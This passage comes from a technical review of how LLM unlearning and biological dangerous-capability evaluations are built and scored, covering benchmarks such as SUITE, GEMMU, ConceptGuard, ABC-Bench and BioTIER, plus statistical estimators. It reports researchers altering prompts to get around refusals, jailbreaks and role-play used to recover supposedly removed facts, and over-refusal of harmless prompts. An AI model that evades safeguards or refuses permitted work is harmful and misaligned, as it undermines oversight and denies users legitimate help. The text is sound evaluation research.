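Every question has 15 variants: ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the training variants and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the test variants, so that a model couldn't pass by learning the style of the training variants. A fact counts as forgotten only if no variant gets the model to reveal it.

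The retain set has 16 levels of distance from the topic. The nearest level contains other facts about the shuttle Challenger. Other questions copy the form of a forget question (how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres) or share a word with the topic (the depth of the Challenger Deep). The rest are general knowledge questions. The five farthest levels appear only in the test.

To see how much this matters, the researchers also made a narrow version with a simpler retain set and only direct questions about the facts to forget. They used each version to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to unlearn the Challenger disaster. In the table, the first three columns of figures give the share of the 25 facts that the model still revealed. The last two give accuracy on SUITE's retain questions after narrow and broad training. JensUn and PDU are recent algorithms, and JensUn++ is the researchers'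 improved version of JensUn.

| Algorithm | Narrow training, narrow test | Narrow training, SUITE test | SUITE training, SUITE test | Retained, narrow training | Retained, SUITE training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 92% | 100% | 100% | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| Gradient difference | 0% | 16% | 4% | 23.8% | 45.2% |
| JensUn | 0% | 12% | 0% | 45.7% | 49.1% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 16% | 96% | 12% | 40.8% | 39.8% |
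| PDU | 12% | 92% | 36% | 39.5% | 46.8% |
| RMU | 4% | 100% | 100% | 46.9% | 49.8% |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 4% | 0% | 47.1% | 50.5% |

RMU looked better than PDU and negative preference optimisation on the narrow test, but it came last on the SUITE test, with every fact still recoverable. Its effect also appeared on every capitalised "Challenger", whatever the subject, and never on the lowercase "challenger".

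Training on SUITE improved forgetting with every algorithm except RMU, and usually improved retention too. But much of the improvement in forgetting came from reverse questions, which SUITE adds to the training data. With negative preference optimisation, the share of facts that reverse questions revealed fell from 92% to 0%, while the share for direct and indirect questions together fell from 28% to 12%. With PDU, the share for direct and indirect questions fell only from 24% to 20%. Broader training therefore worked best on the kinds of question it included, though some of the benefit extended to indirect questions.

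The strict scoring rule also raises the figures, because one revealing answer among dozens is enough to count a fact as known. The answers to some reverse questions are easy to guess because there were only a few space shuttles. With 25 facts, each fact accounts for four percentage points.

The researchers chose each algorithm's settings on the Challenger topic, so a run in which Llama unlearned all four topics in turn is a fairer comparison. In that run, JensUn++ left 3% of the facts recoverable, compared with 14% for JensUn and 29 to 38% for the other three algorithms tested. JensUn++ trains the model to switch to a refusal even partway through a correct answer. None of the model's replies to forget questions were gibberish after JensUn++, compared with 77% after JensUn.

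### Images and text

Images add another source of variation for models that accept them, because a photo can show Tokyo Tower from any angle and in any weather. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined eight earlier unlearning benchmarks for such models in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* Six tested forgetting and retention on the same data used for unlearning. The other two held out part of the forget set but none of the retain set.

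Chew and colleagues' benchmark, GEMMU, covers 139 concepts (real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits). Each concept has different images for unlearning and for testing, in a ratio of five to ten, and the test questions rephrase the training ones. In a typical run, the model seemed to have forgotten more and retained more when tested on the training examples than on the held-out ones. They plot this gap but don't summarize it in a single number. But they report that it was substantially larger for questions with images than for text-only questions, with the same dataset and training settings.

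They give numbers for held-out performance. The table shows how much performance fell on the concepts to forget, as a percentage of the original model's performance. Image questions show a picture of the concept, and text questions give its name. SCRUB trains a model to differ from a frozen copy of itself on the forget set and to match that copy on the retain set.

| Algorithm | LLaVA-1.5-7B, images | LLaVA-1.5-7B, text | Qwen3-VL-8B, images | Qwen3-VL-8B, text |
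| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent | 34.4% | 43.9% | 50.3% | 49.6% |
| Gradient difference | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 86.1% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 16.4% | 34.2% | 56.1% | 46.2% |
| SCRUB | 77.3% | 15.2% | 97.5% | 58.5% |
| RMU | 95.3% | 12.8% | 96.2% | 1.9% |

RMU would pass a test that used only images. After RMU was applied to Qwen, the model's multiple-choice accuracy fell from 88.8% to 2.5% on questions with images, but only from 86.3% to 83.9% on questions with names. The model still had the knowledge but had stopped connecting the images to it. Since 2.5% is far below chance, the model had probably stopped giving usable answers to image questions.

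Gradient difference removed both kinds of knowledge, but it also cut LLaVA's multiple-choice accuracy from 72.3% to 48.5% on images of concepts the model was supposed to keep. Chew and colleagues conclude that no method solves the problem. They also confirmed that models lose facts added by fine-tuning faster than facts from their original training. Six of the eight earlier benchmarks used facts added this way, which is another reason to expect their scores to overstate how well removal works.

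Unlearning may carry over less well from text to images than from images to text. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) found that unlearning with both images and text affected answers to text-only questions more than unlearning with text alone affected answers to questions with images.

### Harmful and harmless uses of one concept

The hardest neighbours to separate from a target are legitimate uses of the same knowledge. In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) test this with 2,583 pairs of examples across 68 concepts, such as cybersecurity, social engineering and disinformation. Each pair contains a harmful and a harmless use of a concept. For cybersecurity, one example might concern breaking into a network and the other protecting it.

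The harmful answers come from an existing dataset of GPT-3.5 outputs. GPT-5 identified the concept in each and wrote a harmless counterpart of similar length and detail, which two annotators helped check. Kale and Harris first trained models on both halves, then applied unlearning with the harmful half as the forget set and the harmless half as the retain set. GPT-5.4 rated the models' answers for harm and helpfulness. Their main measure, contextual separation, is the helpfulness score on harmless questions minus the harm score on harmful ones.

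The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The "harmless half only" model started from the original and was never trained on the harmful answers, so it serves as a reference for successful removal.

| Model | Harm | Helpfulness | Separation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Trained on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Then gradient ascent with a retain set | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
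| Then SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Then UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Harmless half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Trained to refuse harmful requests | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

Gradient ascent did best on harm of the four unlearning methods, but it made the model less helpful than the original. RMU had the best separation but reached only half the reference figure. Its separation rose with the size of the Qwen model, from 0.26 at 3 billion parameters to 0.53 at 32 billion.

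The average also hides large differences between concepts. On the smallest Qwen model, all four methods separated harmful from harmless uses well for anonymity and badly for robotics. Automation was among the three best concepts for three of the methods on that model, but among the three worst for all four on Llama. A good overall score is therefore weak evidence that a method works well for any particular concept.

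Ordinary refusal training beat every unlearning method on separation. The comparison isn't quite fair, because refusal training used extra examples of refusals, but it shows a limit of the measure, which scores a refusal as highly as a lost ability. The questions also come from the training answers, so ConceptGuard tests nearness more than unfamiliar wording. GPT-3.5 wrote one half of the data and GPT-5 the other, so an algorithm might partly be separating their styles. The benchmark also leaves out the most dangerous subjects, such as bioterrorism.

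### Checking a claim of removal

These studies suggest several things to look for when a developer reports that a model has lost a concept:

- The test should use questions and images that played no part in unlearning, for the knowledge to keep as well as the knowledge to forget.
- At least one format should require different tokens in the answer. The order of options matters too. In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026), unlearned models got some science questions wrong in the original order, and 25% of those came out right in every other order tested. The figure for a retrained model was 6%.
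- For a model that handles images, Yoon and colleagues recommend text-only and image-only questions, new pairings of images and text, and requests for captions. They would compare the results with a model trained without the forget set.
- The report should say how it combines rewordings. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) uses the worst result for facts to forget and the average for facts to keep. An average over the forget questions could hide one wording that always works.
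- The retain questions should include close neighbours and legitimate uses of the concept, in more than one format.
- Each algorithm needs its own settings. Chew and colleagues found that RMU clearly beat a rival at one learning rate and clearly lost to it at another.

A held-out set can miss some forms too, and the SUITE paper acknowledges that SUITE may have blind spots. Role-play, other jailbreaks and questions in French and Spanish, none of which were used in training, raised the share of recoverable facts by at most two percentage points. That is reassuring, but French and Spanish share an alphabet with English, and the Hindi result suggests that a different script could be harder.

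More variants help only with the forms that test writers think of. If a model still reveals a fact under 5% of possible phrasings, a random draw of 45 phrasings would catch it about 90% of the time. If the figure were 1%, the draw would catch it about 36% of the time. But test writers don't draw at random from everything a person could ask. All of SUITE's Challenger questions about forgetting also concern the same 25 facts, so they can't show whether other facts about the disaster survived, as omitted facts did in the experiment with fictitious authors. A correct answer that guessing can't explain refutes a claim of complete removal, while a failure to answer supports the claim only for the facts and forms tested.

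## Building a dangerous-capability test and checking its questions

SUITE lists 25 facts about the Challenger disaster and asks about each one in many ways. Someone testing whether a model could help with a biological weapon has no such list. They have to work out what an attacker would need to know and do, then write questions about each part. If they overlook a part, the test won't cover it. They also have to check that their questions test dangerous knowledge rather than something else.

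### From a threat to a list of questions

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) documents this process in unusual detail. The researchers built the framework, which covers bacterial weapons, because they thought earlier benchmarks, including WMDP, had three weaknesses. Large sets of separate questions don't show which steps of an attack a model could help with. They also take little account of the difference between a government laboratory and a few amateurs, and they leave out parts of an attack that aren't biology, such as choosing a target.

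The researchers illustrate the first weakness with two imaginary models that answer the same 100 questions, in ten groups of ten. One model gets four right in every group, for a total of 40. The other gets every question right in five groups and none in the rest, for a total of 50. The second model scores higher, but which model is more dangerous depends on what each group measures, and the total doesn't show which groups a model did well in.

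Their framework therefore starts from a description of the whole attack and divides it into smaller and smaller parts.

| Level | Meaning | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Category | A broad stage of activity, such as production | 9 |
| Element | A component of a category | 27 |
| Task | Something an attacker would do to complete an element | 117 |
| Query | A question an attacker might ask while doing a task | 2,991 written, 1,361 kept |
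| Prompt | The exact text that goes to the model | over 7,000 candidates, 1,010 kept |

The researchers drafted the categories and elements from the literature and asked ten biosecurity experts what was missing. The same experts then listed the tasks. They left out tasks that any terrorist would face and concentrated on requirements that should stay the same for at least five years.

Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology wrote the queries. The researchers included the second group because amateurs would ask different questions from specialists. At least three people wrote queries for each task, and five wrote them for each task where the experts had predicted that AI could help a lot.

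The researchers then cut more than half of the queries. They dropped those that were incomprehensible or easy for anyone to answer without AI, and merged those with the same meaning. They set aside general questions about terrorism for other tests, and moved some very specific requests to the next stage.

The number of queries left in a category ranges from 30 to 279, so in an average over all queries, the largest category would count about nine times as much as the smallest. But these numbers mostly reflect how many tasks the experts listed and how many distinct questions people thought of, not how much each stage matters to an attack. The hierarchy at least lets a tester report each category separately.

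The second paper, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025), covers the prompts. People wrote some of them online, and others came from exercises in which participants acted as attackers and from existing benchmarks. After removing duplicates, the researchers kept only prompts that were hard to answer with ordinary search tools, since a model that repeats what a search engine would find gives an attacker little extra help (usually called uplift).

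The uplift rule narrows the target population from all hazardous knowledge about bacteria to questions on which a model could do better than a search engine. That makes sense for judging how much a new model adds to the risk. But a developer who used these prompts to check an unlearned model would not learn whether it still knows hazardous material that is easy to find online, because the researchers removed those questions.

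Ackerman and colleagues also note that the framework doesn't cover viruses, specialised biological AI models or language models that control laboratory equipment. The people who worked on it have no known experience of planning biological attacks, so they relied on past cases and deduction, and a determined attacker might think of a route they missed. Ackerman and colleagues recommend using the benchmark alongside other methods, such as red teaming, in which people act as attackers and try to get help from the model.

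They also argue that other researchers can criticise the structure because it is explicit. But they share the full list of tasks only with vetted users and leave the details of four of the nine categories out of the public paper, since a complete list could serve as a plan for an attack. This is a good reason, but the restrictions prevent most outsiders from looking for missing tasks.

### The pilot

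In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tried the 1,010 prompts on one unnamed open model. They altered the prompts to get around refusals, but the model still refused about 8.1% of them. After they removed the refusals and a few nonsensical replies, 942 answers remained.

Fifteen experts rated the answers for accuracy, completeness and the hazard they would pose if published, each on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers used a score of 6 as a cautious threshold for concern and 8 as a more permissive one.

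| Rating | Average | Answers at 6 or above | Answers at 8 or above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 7.32 | 87.7% | 62.8% |
| Completeness | 4.75 | 42.3% | 13.0% |
| Hazard | 3.43 | 17.8% | 5.0% |
| All three together | – | 10.0% | 1.0% |

Most of this model's accurate answers were too incomplete or too harmless to cause much concern, and only a tenth of all its answers reached 6 on every scale. A multiple-choice test would have made the model look alarming because it records only accuracy. The researchers concluded that the model posed a fairly low risk, although they found its low refusal rate worrying.

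These are experts' opinions of written answers. Nobody tried to follow the answers, and the experts didn't rate a baseline of answers that people had found with a search engine. Because the pilot used only one model, it also can't show whether the test would distinguish a more dangerous model from a less dangerous one. Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. The paper says 124 prompts exceeded the cautious threshold on a combined risk score, which would be 13% of 942, but gives the share as 10.1%.

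Scores were similar across the nine categories. The researchers take this as a sign that the developer should improve the model's safeguards in general rather than for particular stages. The comparison is weak for the smallest category, where a single answer seems to change the score by 5.6 percentage points.

### Testing what an agent can do

A written answer is only indirect evidence of what a model can do with software and tools. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, test models as agents, which means that the model can run code, search the web and check its own work. They set out seven principles for such tests:

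- The tasks should measure abilities that could help an attacker, without spreading dangerous information.
- The model should have the tools that it would have in real use.
- The tasks should sample a range of abilities.
- They should correspond to steps on a path to harm.
- The scoring should be objective and repeatable.
- It should be fast enough to keep up with new models.
- Human experts should attempt the same tasks, under clearly stated conditions.

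ABC-Bench has three tasks, each with up to ten variations. One is to design DNA fragments that fit together into a longer sequence, and another is to program a laboratory robot to assemble DNA. The third concerns the safety screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders.

Eight models attempted each task ten times, and experts in molecular biology spent a total of 175 hours on the same tasks. The experts' average scores were 0.33 for fragment design, 0.22 for screening and 0.20 for the robot task. Some models got perfect scores on fragment design or the robot task, and Liu and colleagues report that every model they tested beat the median expert on all three tasks. But three models refused every attempt at the screening task, so there is no direct evidence of how well they could do it.

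The researchers also checked whether success on the robot task carried over to a real laboratory. An older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, wrote scripts for a robot in three separate experiments, and all three produced the intended DNA. A person passed error messages back to the model until each script ran, which may be why it did better in the laboratory than in the simulation.

Liu and colleagues say that their tasks don't test every step on the path to harm. If an attacker has to complete $k$ steps in a row and has probability $p_i$ of completing step $i$ after completing the ones before it, the chance of completing them all is

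$$P=p_1\times p_2\times\cdots\times p_k .$$

Suppose a person using a model has a 90% chance of completing each of three tested steps. The chance of completing all three is 0.9³, or about 73%. If there is also an untested step with a 10% chance, the chance of completing all four is about 7%. The result for the tested steps is an upper limit, and leaving out a step can make the model look more dangerous than it is. But this holds only if there is one fixed path. Ackerman and colleagues found that their experts described many alternative routes, and a model that fails a tested step may still be able to help with a different route.

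The principles also limit which tasks a test can include. A program can check whether DNA fragments fit together, but it can't easily judge advice about organising a project, so a test that requires automatic scoring will probably lack such tasks. Ackerman and colleagues instead use prompts that call for long answers on almost any part of an attack, and experts have to read every answer.

### Sorting prompts by risk

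Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, sort the 542 prompts in their benchmark into three sets by who should get an answer. The 249 prompts in the highest-risk set concern topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, and a model should refuse to answer them for ordinary users. Another 149 concern research with both good and bad uses, which verified scientists should be able to discuss. A model should always answer the remaining 144, which are harmless, though some are deliberately close to the boundary.

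Each set is divided into themes, and each theme into categories. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts by hand, and a prompt was kept only if the reviewers agreed on it. The researchers then counted the prompts for each theme, type of organism and style of request, and wrote more where they found gaps. This is close to how a survey statistician would check a sampling frame, but it can find only gaps within the researchers' own outline, not themes the outline left out.

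BioTIER's harmless set is useful for detecting overcoverage, because a model that refuses those prompts has safeguards that cover material they shouldn't. But the benchmark measures refusals, and a model can refuse a question it could answer. Refusals also change after a model's release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that one Anthropic model answered about 37% of the harmless prompts at first and 57% in early November 2026.

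| Test | What it measures | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark | Experts' ratings of written answers across a whole attack | Viruses, agents with tools, easily found information |
| ABC-Bench | Success at three practical tasks | Most other steps on the path to harm |
| BioTIER | Refusal of risky prompts and answers to harmless ones | Whether the model has the ability |

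None of these tests measures whether a person with a model succeeds where a person without one would fail. Marshall and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory procedures relevant to virology, with or without help from models from mid-2025. The trial found no statistically significant overall benefit from the models, though there were signs of a benefit on some steps. So few people in either group completed the whole procedure that the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

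### Questions that give away their answers

A test can also contain questions that don't belong in it. *Deep Ignorance* audited WMDP's 1,273 biology questions by showing three models the four answer choices without the question. All three chose the right answer for 405 of them, or 31.8%. If the models had guessed independently, this would have happened for about one question in 64, or 20 in all. *Deep Ignorance* removed the 405 questions and used the remaining 868 as its multiple-choice test of the filtered models.

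A model may pick the right answer without seeing the question because that answer is longer or more carefully worded than the wrong ones. It may also have seen the public test during training, or know enough biology to recognise the only true statement among the four. In that last case, the question still measures some knowledge of the subject, so the 405 are not all worthless. The audit may also have been too lenient, because it kept any question that only two of the three models could answer without seeing it.

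If the target population is questions that nobody can answer without hazardous knowledge, these shortcut questions are overcoverage. (If it is all questions about hazardous biology, they belong there but measure it badly, which is measurement error.) Either way, they affect the overall score, which is a weighted average of the two parts:

$$S_{\text{all}}=\frac{405}{1273}\,S_{\text{shortcut}}+\frac{868}{1273}\,S_{\text{other}}\approx 0.318\,S_{\text{shortcut}}+0.682\,S_{\text{other}}$$

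The table illustrates the effect of the mix. The 43.0% and 35.4% are the scores of the unfiltered model and a strongly filtered one on the 868 questions in *Deep Ignorance*. The other figures are invented.

| Model | 405 shortcut questions | 868 other questions | Whole test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knows nothing but finds every shortcut | 100% | 25% | 48.9% |
| Unfiltered | 70% | 43.0% | 51.6% |
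| Filtered | 70% | 35.4% | 46.4% |
| Unfiltered, but can't use shortcuts | 25% | 43.0% | 37.3% |

A model with no relevant knowledge could score almost 49%, which is nearly double the score from guessing and close to the unfiltered model's 51.6%. The shortcut questions also make filtering look less effective. Filtering lowers the score by 7.6 points on the questions without shortcuts but by only 5.2 on the whole test.

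The last row shows a worse problem for anyone testing unlearning. If an algorithm damages the model's general ability to compare answer choices, the overall score falls by 14 points even though the model does as well as before on the 868 questions. A developer could easily mistake that drop for successful removal.

Deleting the shortcut questions corrects the score but can create a new gap in coverage. If shortcuts are more common in some topics than others, the remaining 868 questions will represent those topics less well than the full test did. Checking this requires a topic label for every question.

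### Questions that no longer separate models

Questions also become less useful as models improve. A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer distinguish between models, usually because they all score very well. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a survey of 60 widely used benchmarks that found signs of saturation in nearly half of them. Test writers usually respond by writing harder questions, but this takes so much time and money that they struggle to keep up.

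Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, can show which questions are still informative. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) recommends it for AI benchmarks because it treats the ability of a model and the properties of a question separately. A common version gives the probability of a correct answer as

$$P=c+\frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

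Here $\theta$ is the model's ability and $b$ is the question's difficulty, both on the same scale. The discrimination $a$ is how sharply the question separates models whose ability is just above that difficulty from models whose ability is just below it, and $c$ is the chance of guessing the answer. Researchers estimate all of these numbers together from a table of which models answered which questions correctly.

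A question with four choices has $c=0.25$. If $a=1$, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly, and a model one unit better has a 79.8% chance. This 17-point gap is easy to detect with enough questions of this kind. If the two models are instead four and five units above the difficulty, their chances are 98.7% and 99.5%. The gap is then only 0.8 points, so the question barely distinguishes the models even though they still differ by one unit of ability.

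Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied this theory to biology tests in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, written for RAND, an American research organisation, to learn what benchmark results show about new AI capabilities. They found that many tasks no longer provide useful information, but a group of harder tasks still distinguishes between models. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter for real-world risk.

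An average over all the tasks would understate those gains. If nine tenths of a test is saturated and a new model improves by 30 points on the rest, its overall score rises by only three points, even though the improvement may be in the abilities that people worry about. But the link between the difficult tasks and real danger is still a hypothesis. Item response theory uses only right and wrong answers, so it cannot show whether a question is hard because it needs rare laboratory experience or because it is badly worded.

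A saturated question, which every model answers correctly, can't rank the models, but it does show that they all have that piece of knowledge. It can also be useful for testing unlearning, because a wrong answer after unlearning marks a clear change. A developer who keeps only the questions that separate current models may therefore drop whole topics on which they all do well.

Item response theory can also show how much questions repeat each other. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted it to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. For several benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to recover a model's score on the full benchmark, which reduced the amount of testing needed by 97 to 99%. Most of the differences between models were explained by how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are, and how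 they handle harm that depends on context.

Those benchmarks measure how safely a model behaves rather than whether it has a dangerous ability, so the savings may be smaller for tests like WMDP. The ten questions also reproduce the score on the full benchmark, including any error caused by its gaps. The small random forget sets that Pal and colleagues tested have the same limitation.

The model also assumes that, among language models of equal ability, a right answer to one question doesn't make a right answer to another more likely. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* warns that AI benchmarks may break this assumption. For example, several questions may depend on the same fact, and a language model that knows it will get them all right. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* also audits benchmarks question by question and aims to identify which capabilities they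 measure, but it can analyse only questions that have already been written.

### Repeatable scores with missing topics

A developer can make a score very repeatable without making the test more complete. In the framework that Messing calls total evaluation error, the variance of an average score is a sum of contributions from each part of the process. In a much simplified form,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score})\approx\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{M}$$

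where $N$ is the number of test items, $V$ is the number of ways of wording the prompt and $M$ is the number of models that grade the answers. The full version also has terms for combinations, such as a judge that is unusually strict about certain items. Adding items reduces only the first of these three contributions. If a test has one judge with unusual standards, 10,000 items will measure that judge's opinion very precisely.

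Messing demonstrates this with Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The target was the average result over three judge models and five prompt wordings. With one judge and one wording, the usual 95% intervals contained the target only 78% of the time at 2,000 comparisons. They contained it more often at 100 comparisons, because more data made the intervals narrower but left them centred on the wrong value.

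A small trial run can show where to spend money. On a safety benchmark with 141 items, using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% and cost nine times as much. Running every combination of five wordings, three judges and eight repetitions cost 120 times as much as using one of each, but reduced the error by only another 5%.

None of this helps with missing topics. The coverage bias, $W(\bar Y_c-\bar Y_u)$, doesn't contain $N$, $V$ or $M$, so increasing them doesn't change it. Messing gives the example of a toxicity benchmark with no coded hate speech, which would produce "precise and incomplete estimates", and says survey researchers call this coverage error.

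### What developers say about the gaps

A test's users need to know about any gaps in it. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) asks developers to connect each chemical or biological test to a specific threat, and offers sample wording. In one example, the developer is worried about a small group with about $15,000 and at most an undergraduate science education. The developer assumes that specialised laboratory techniques are a major barrier for such groups, so it tests whether the model can solve laboratory problems in virology.

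Another part of the sample text states that a benchmark "does not specifically include pathogens that have been used as bioweapons", but still calls it informative. A statement like this shows readers what the developer has assumed about the missing part. Ackerman and colleagues question this assumption. They point out that there is often less public laboratory information about dangerous bacteria than about common ones, but more about their history as weapons, so a model could know either more or less about the dangerous ones. Models scored similarly on WMDP's public questions and on the questions its developers considered too sensitive to publish, which is some evidence that such substitutes can work.

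Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists limitations in its testing of a 32-billion-parameter model that specialises in code. For cybersecurity, Meta used WMDP questions, 40 public hacking challenges, ten simulated machines and 12 private tasks. Meta acknowledges that these don't cover all the relevant skills and that areas such as long, coordinated attacks and cloud systems are underrepresented. The tests also gave the model only basic tools and didn't include a realistic company network.

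Meta's chemical and biological tests covered knowledge and experimental design, and Meta says other abilities could also help an attacker. It sorts its tests into public tests, private tests of dual-use abilities, and private tests of high-risk abilities. It lists no private dual-use test for experimental design.

Meta concluded that releasing the model was unlikely to increase risk because it did no better overall than three other open models. This argument depends less on complete coverage than a claim about the model's absolute ability would. Let $d_c$ be the average difference between two models on the covered part of a subject and $d_u$ the difference on the missing part. The error in the comparison is then

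$$W(d_c-d_u),$$

which is zero if the models differ by the same amount on both parts. For instance, if both score 20 points lower on the missing topics, the comparison is still right. It would be wrong if the new model were unusually good at something the tests left out, which is possible for a model with specialised training.

Some of Meta's tests also did little to distinguish the models. None of the four could fully break into any of the ten simulated machines. In item response theory terms, these tasks were too difficult for all of them, which hides differences just as saturation does. Meta therefore also reported the average share of intermediate steps each model completed, which ranged from 41 to 54%.

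*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several new biology tests from OpenAI's system card, the document that reports how OpenAI tested the model before release. In one, the model has to predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics. In another, it has to invent methods in computational biology. OpenAI says it included that test because scientific creativity could lead to dangerous lines of research "that are hard to anticipate", and it calls the task a useful proxy for such creativity. An outside group also had the model plan and carry out simulated laboratory work on three harmless organisms.

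A test of creativity is one response to undercoverage. OpenAI can't list routes to harm that nobody has thought of, so it tests a general ability that might help someone find them. But a model's poor performance at inventing prediction methods is only weak evidence that it would be bad at finding a dangerous route. OpenAI calls both of its own tests exploratory.

Other statements from developers are about overall risk, and Marshall and colleagues summarise them as of mid-2026. Anthropic had applied its stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training work towards known biological weapons. It judged that the model fell short of the next threshold, which covers help for experts and new kinds of weapons. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.5 in its "High" category for biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind had put Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical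 level for these weapons but used precautionary safeguards anyway.

These classifications are about what people could do with a model, which is much broader than any set of questions. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests reading safety tests like any scientific experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. Readers can't learn either from a threshold decision alone, because it could rest on broad evidence or on a narrow test and a cautious guess about the rest.

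Developers also differ in how they describe the precision of their scores. Meta warns that its intervals for biology combine uncertainty from the limited number of questions with uncertainty from different answers to the same question. Messing notes that OpenAI calculated the intervals in its GPT-5 card from repeated attempts at the same problems and warned that they could be too narrow. Neither company's intervals include the error from topics missing from the test.

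Outsiders can examine only some of these tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had quickly saturated all the publicly described benchmarks, including those designed to capture practical laboratory skills, and that developers revealed little about most of their other tests. Keeping tests secret can keep the questions out of training data and away from attackers, but it also makes gaps harder for outsiders to find. Several developers use the tasks in ABC-Bench, so they may all be missing the same steps unless their private tests cover what it omits.

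## Adjusting scores with auxiliary data

Running every question in a large test is expensive. Testing one model on HELM, a collection of benchmarks, can cost more than $9,000 in fees, and developers also have to pay people to grade answers to open-ended tasks. Many evaluators therefore run a sample of the questions and estimate the full score. Survey statisticians have long made estimates from samples of people, and they improve them with auxiliary data, which is information about each member of the population or about the population as a whole. AI researchers have started to use the same methods.

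### Four ways to estimate a score from a sample

In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) treat the questions in a test as a finite population and estimate the model's average score on all of them or on those in one category. They assume a probability sample, in which every question has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

Horvitz–Thompson weighting divides each result by that chance. Let $N$ be the number of questions on the list $U$, $S$ the sample, $y_j$ the score on question $j$ (1 for right and 0 for wrong) and $\pi_j$ the question's chance of selection:

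$$\hat\theta_{HT}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j\in S}\frac{y_j}{\pi_j}$$

Suppose a test has 900 short questions and 100 long ones, and the tester draws 50 of each. Each short question had a 1 in 18 chance of being drawn, so it counts as 18 questions, while each long one counts as two. If the model gets 80% of the short questions right and 20% of the long ones, the plain average is 50%, but the weighted estimate is (40 × 18 + 10 × 2) / 1,000 = 74%. According to Kawano and colleagues, Pinterest uses this kind of estimator to track how common forbidden content is on its site.

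Prediction-powered inference also uses a cheap prediction $f_j$ of the score on every listed question. The prediction might come from a language model acting as a judge, or from earlier models' results on the same question. The method averages the predictions over the whole list, then corrects this average using the errors found in the sample:

$$\hat\theta_{PPI}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j\in U}f_j+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j\in S}\frac{y_j-f_j}{\pi_j}$$

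In another invented example, a test has 1,000 questions, and the model's predicted accuracy on all of them is 0.60. The tester draws 100 at random. The predicted accuracy on those 100 is 0.50, but the model gets only 40 right, an observed accuracy of 0.40. The predictions were 0.10 too high on the sample, so the adjusted estimate for the full test is 0.60 + (0.40 − 0.50) = 0.50. Equivalently, the tester can add 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 to the observed 0.40, because the predictions suggest that the sample was harder than the full test.

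Survey statisticians have known this formula since the 1970s as the difference estimator, as Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, points out. For a simple random sample of $n$ questions, its variance is

$$\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\frac{S_e^2}{n},$$

where $S_e^2$ is the variance of the prediction errors. Predictions that are always 10 points too high do no harm, because the correction removes the error completely. But errors that vary a lot from question to question make the estimate noisy, sometimes noisier than if the tester had ignored the predictions.

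The regression version avoids most of this risk by applying only part of the correction. Survey statisticians call it the generalised regression estimator, and machine learning researchers know it as PPI++:

$$\hat\theta_{reg}=\hat\theta_{HT}+\lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j\in U}f_j-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j\in S}\frac{f_j}{\pi_j}\right)$$

Regressing the observed scores on the predictions gives $\lambda$. It is close to zero if the predictions are useless, and setting it to one gives prediction-powered inference. In the invented example, $\lambda=0.5$ would give 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.45.

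With all three methods, a category with few sampled questions still gets a noisy estimate. Fay–Herriot smoothing, which statisticians developed to estimate incomes in small places, combines a category's own estimate with what the other categories suggest. It fits a regression across categories, using information such as the average predicted score in each. Let $z_i$ be the category's own estimate, $d_i$ the variance of that estimate, $r_i$ the value from the regression, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the true category scores around the regression. The smoothed estimate is

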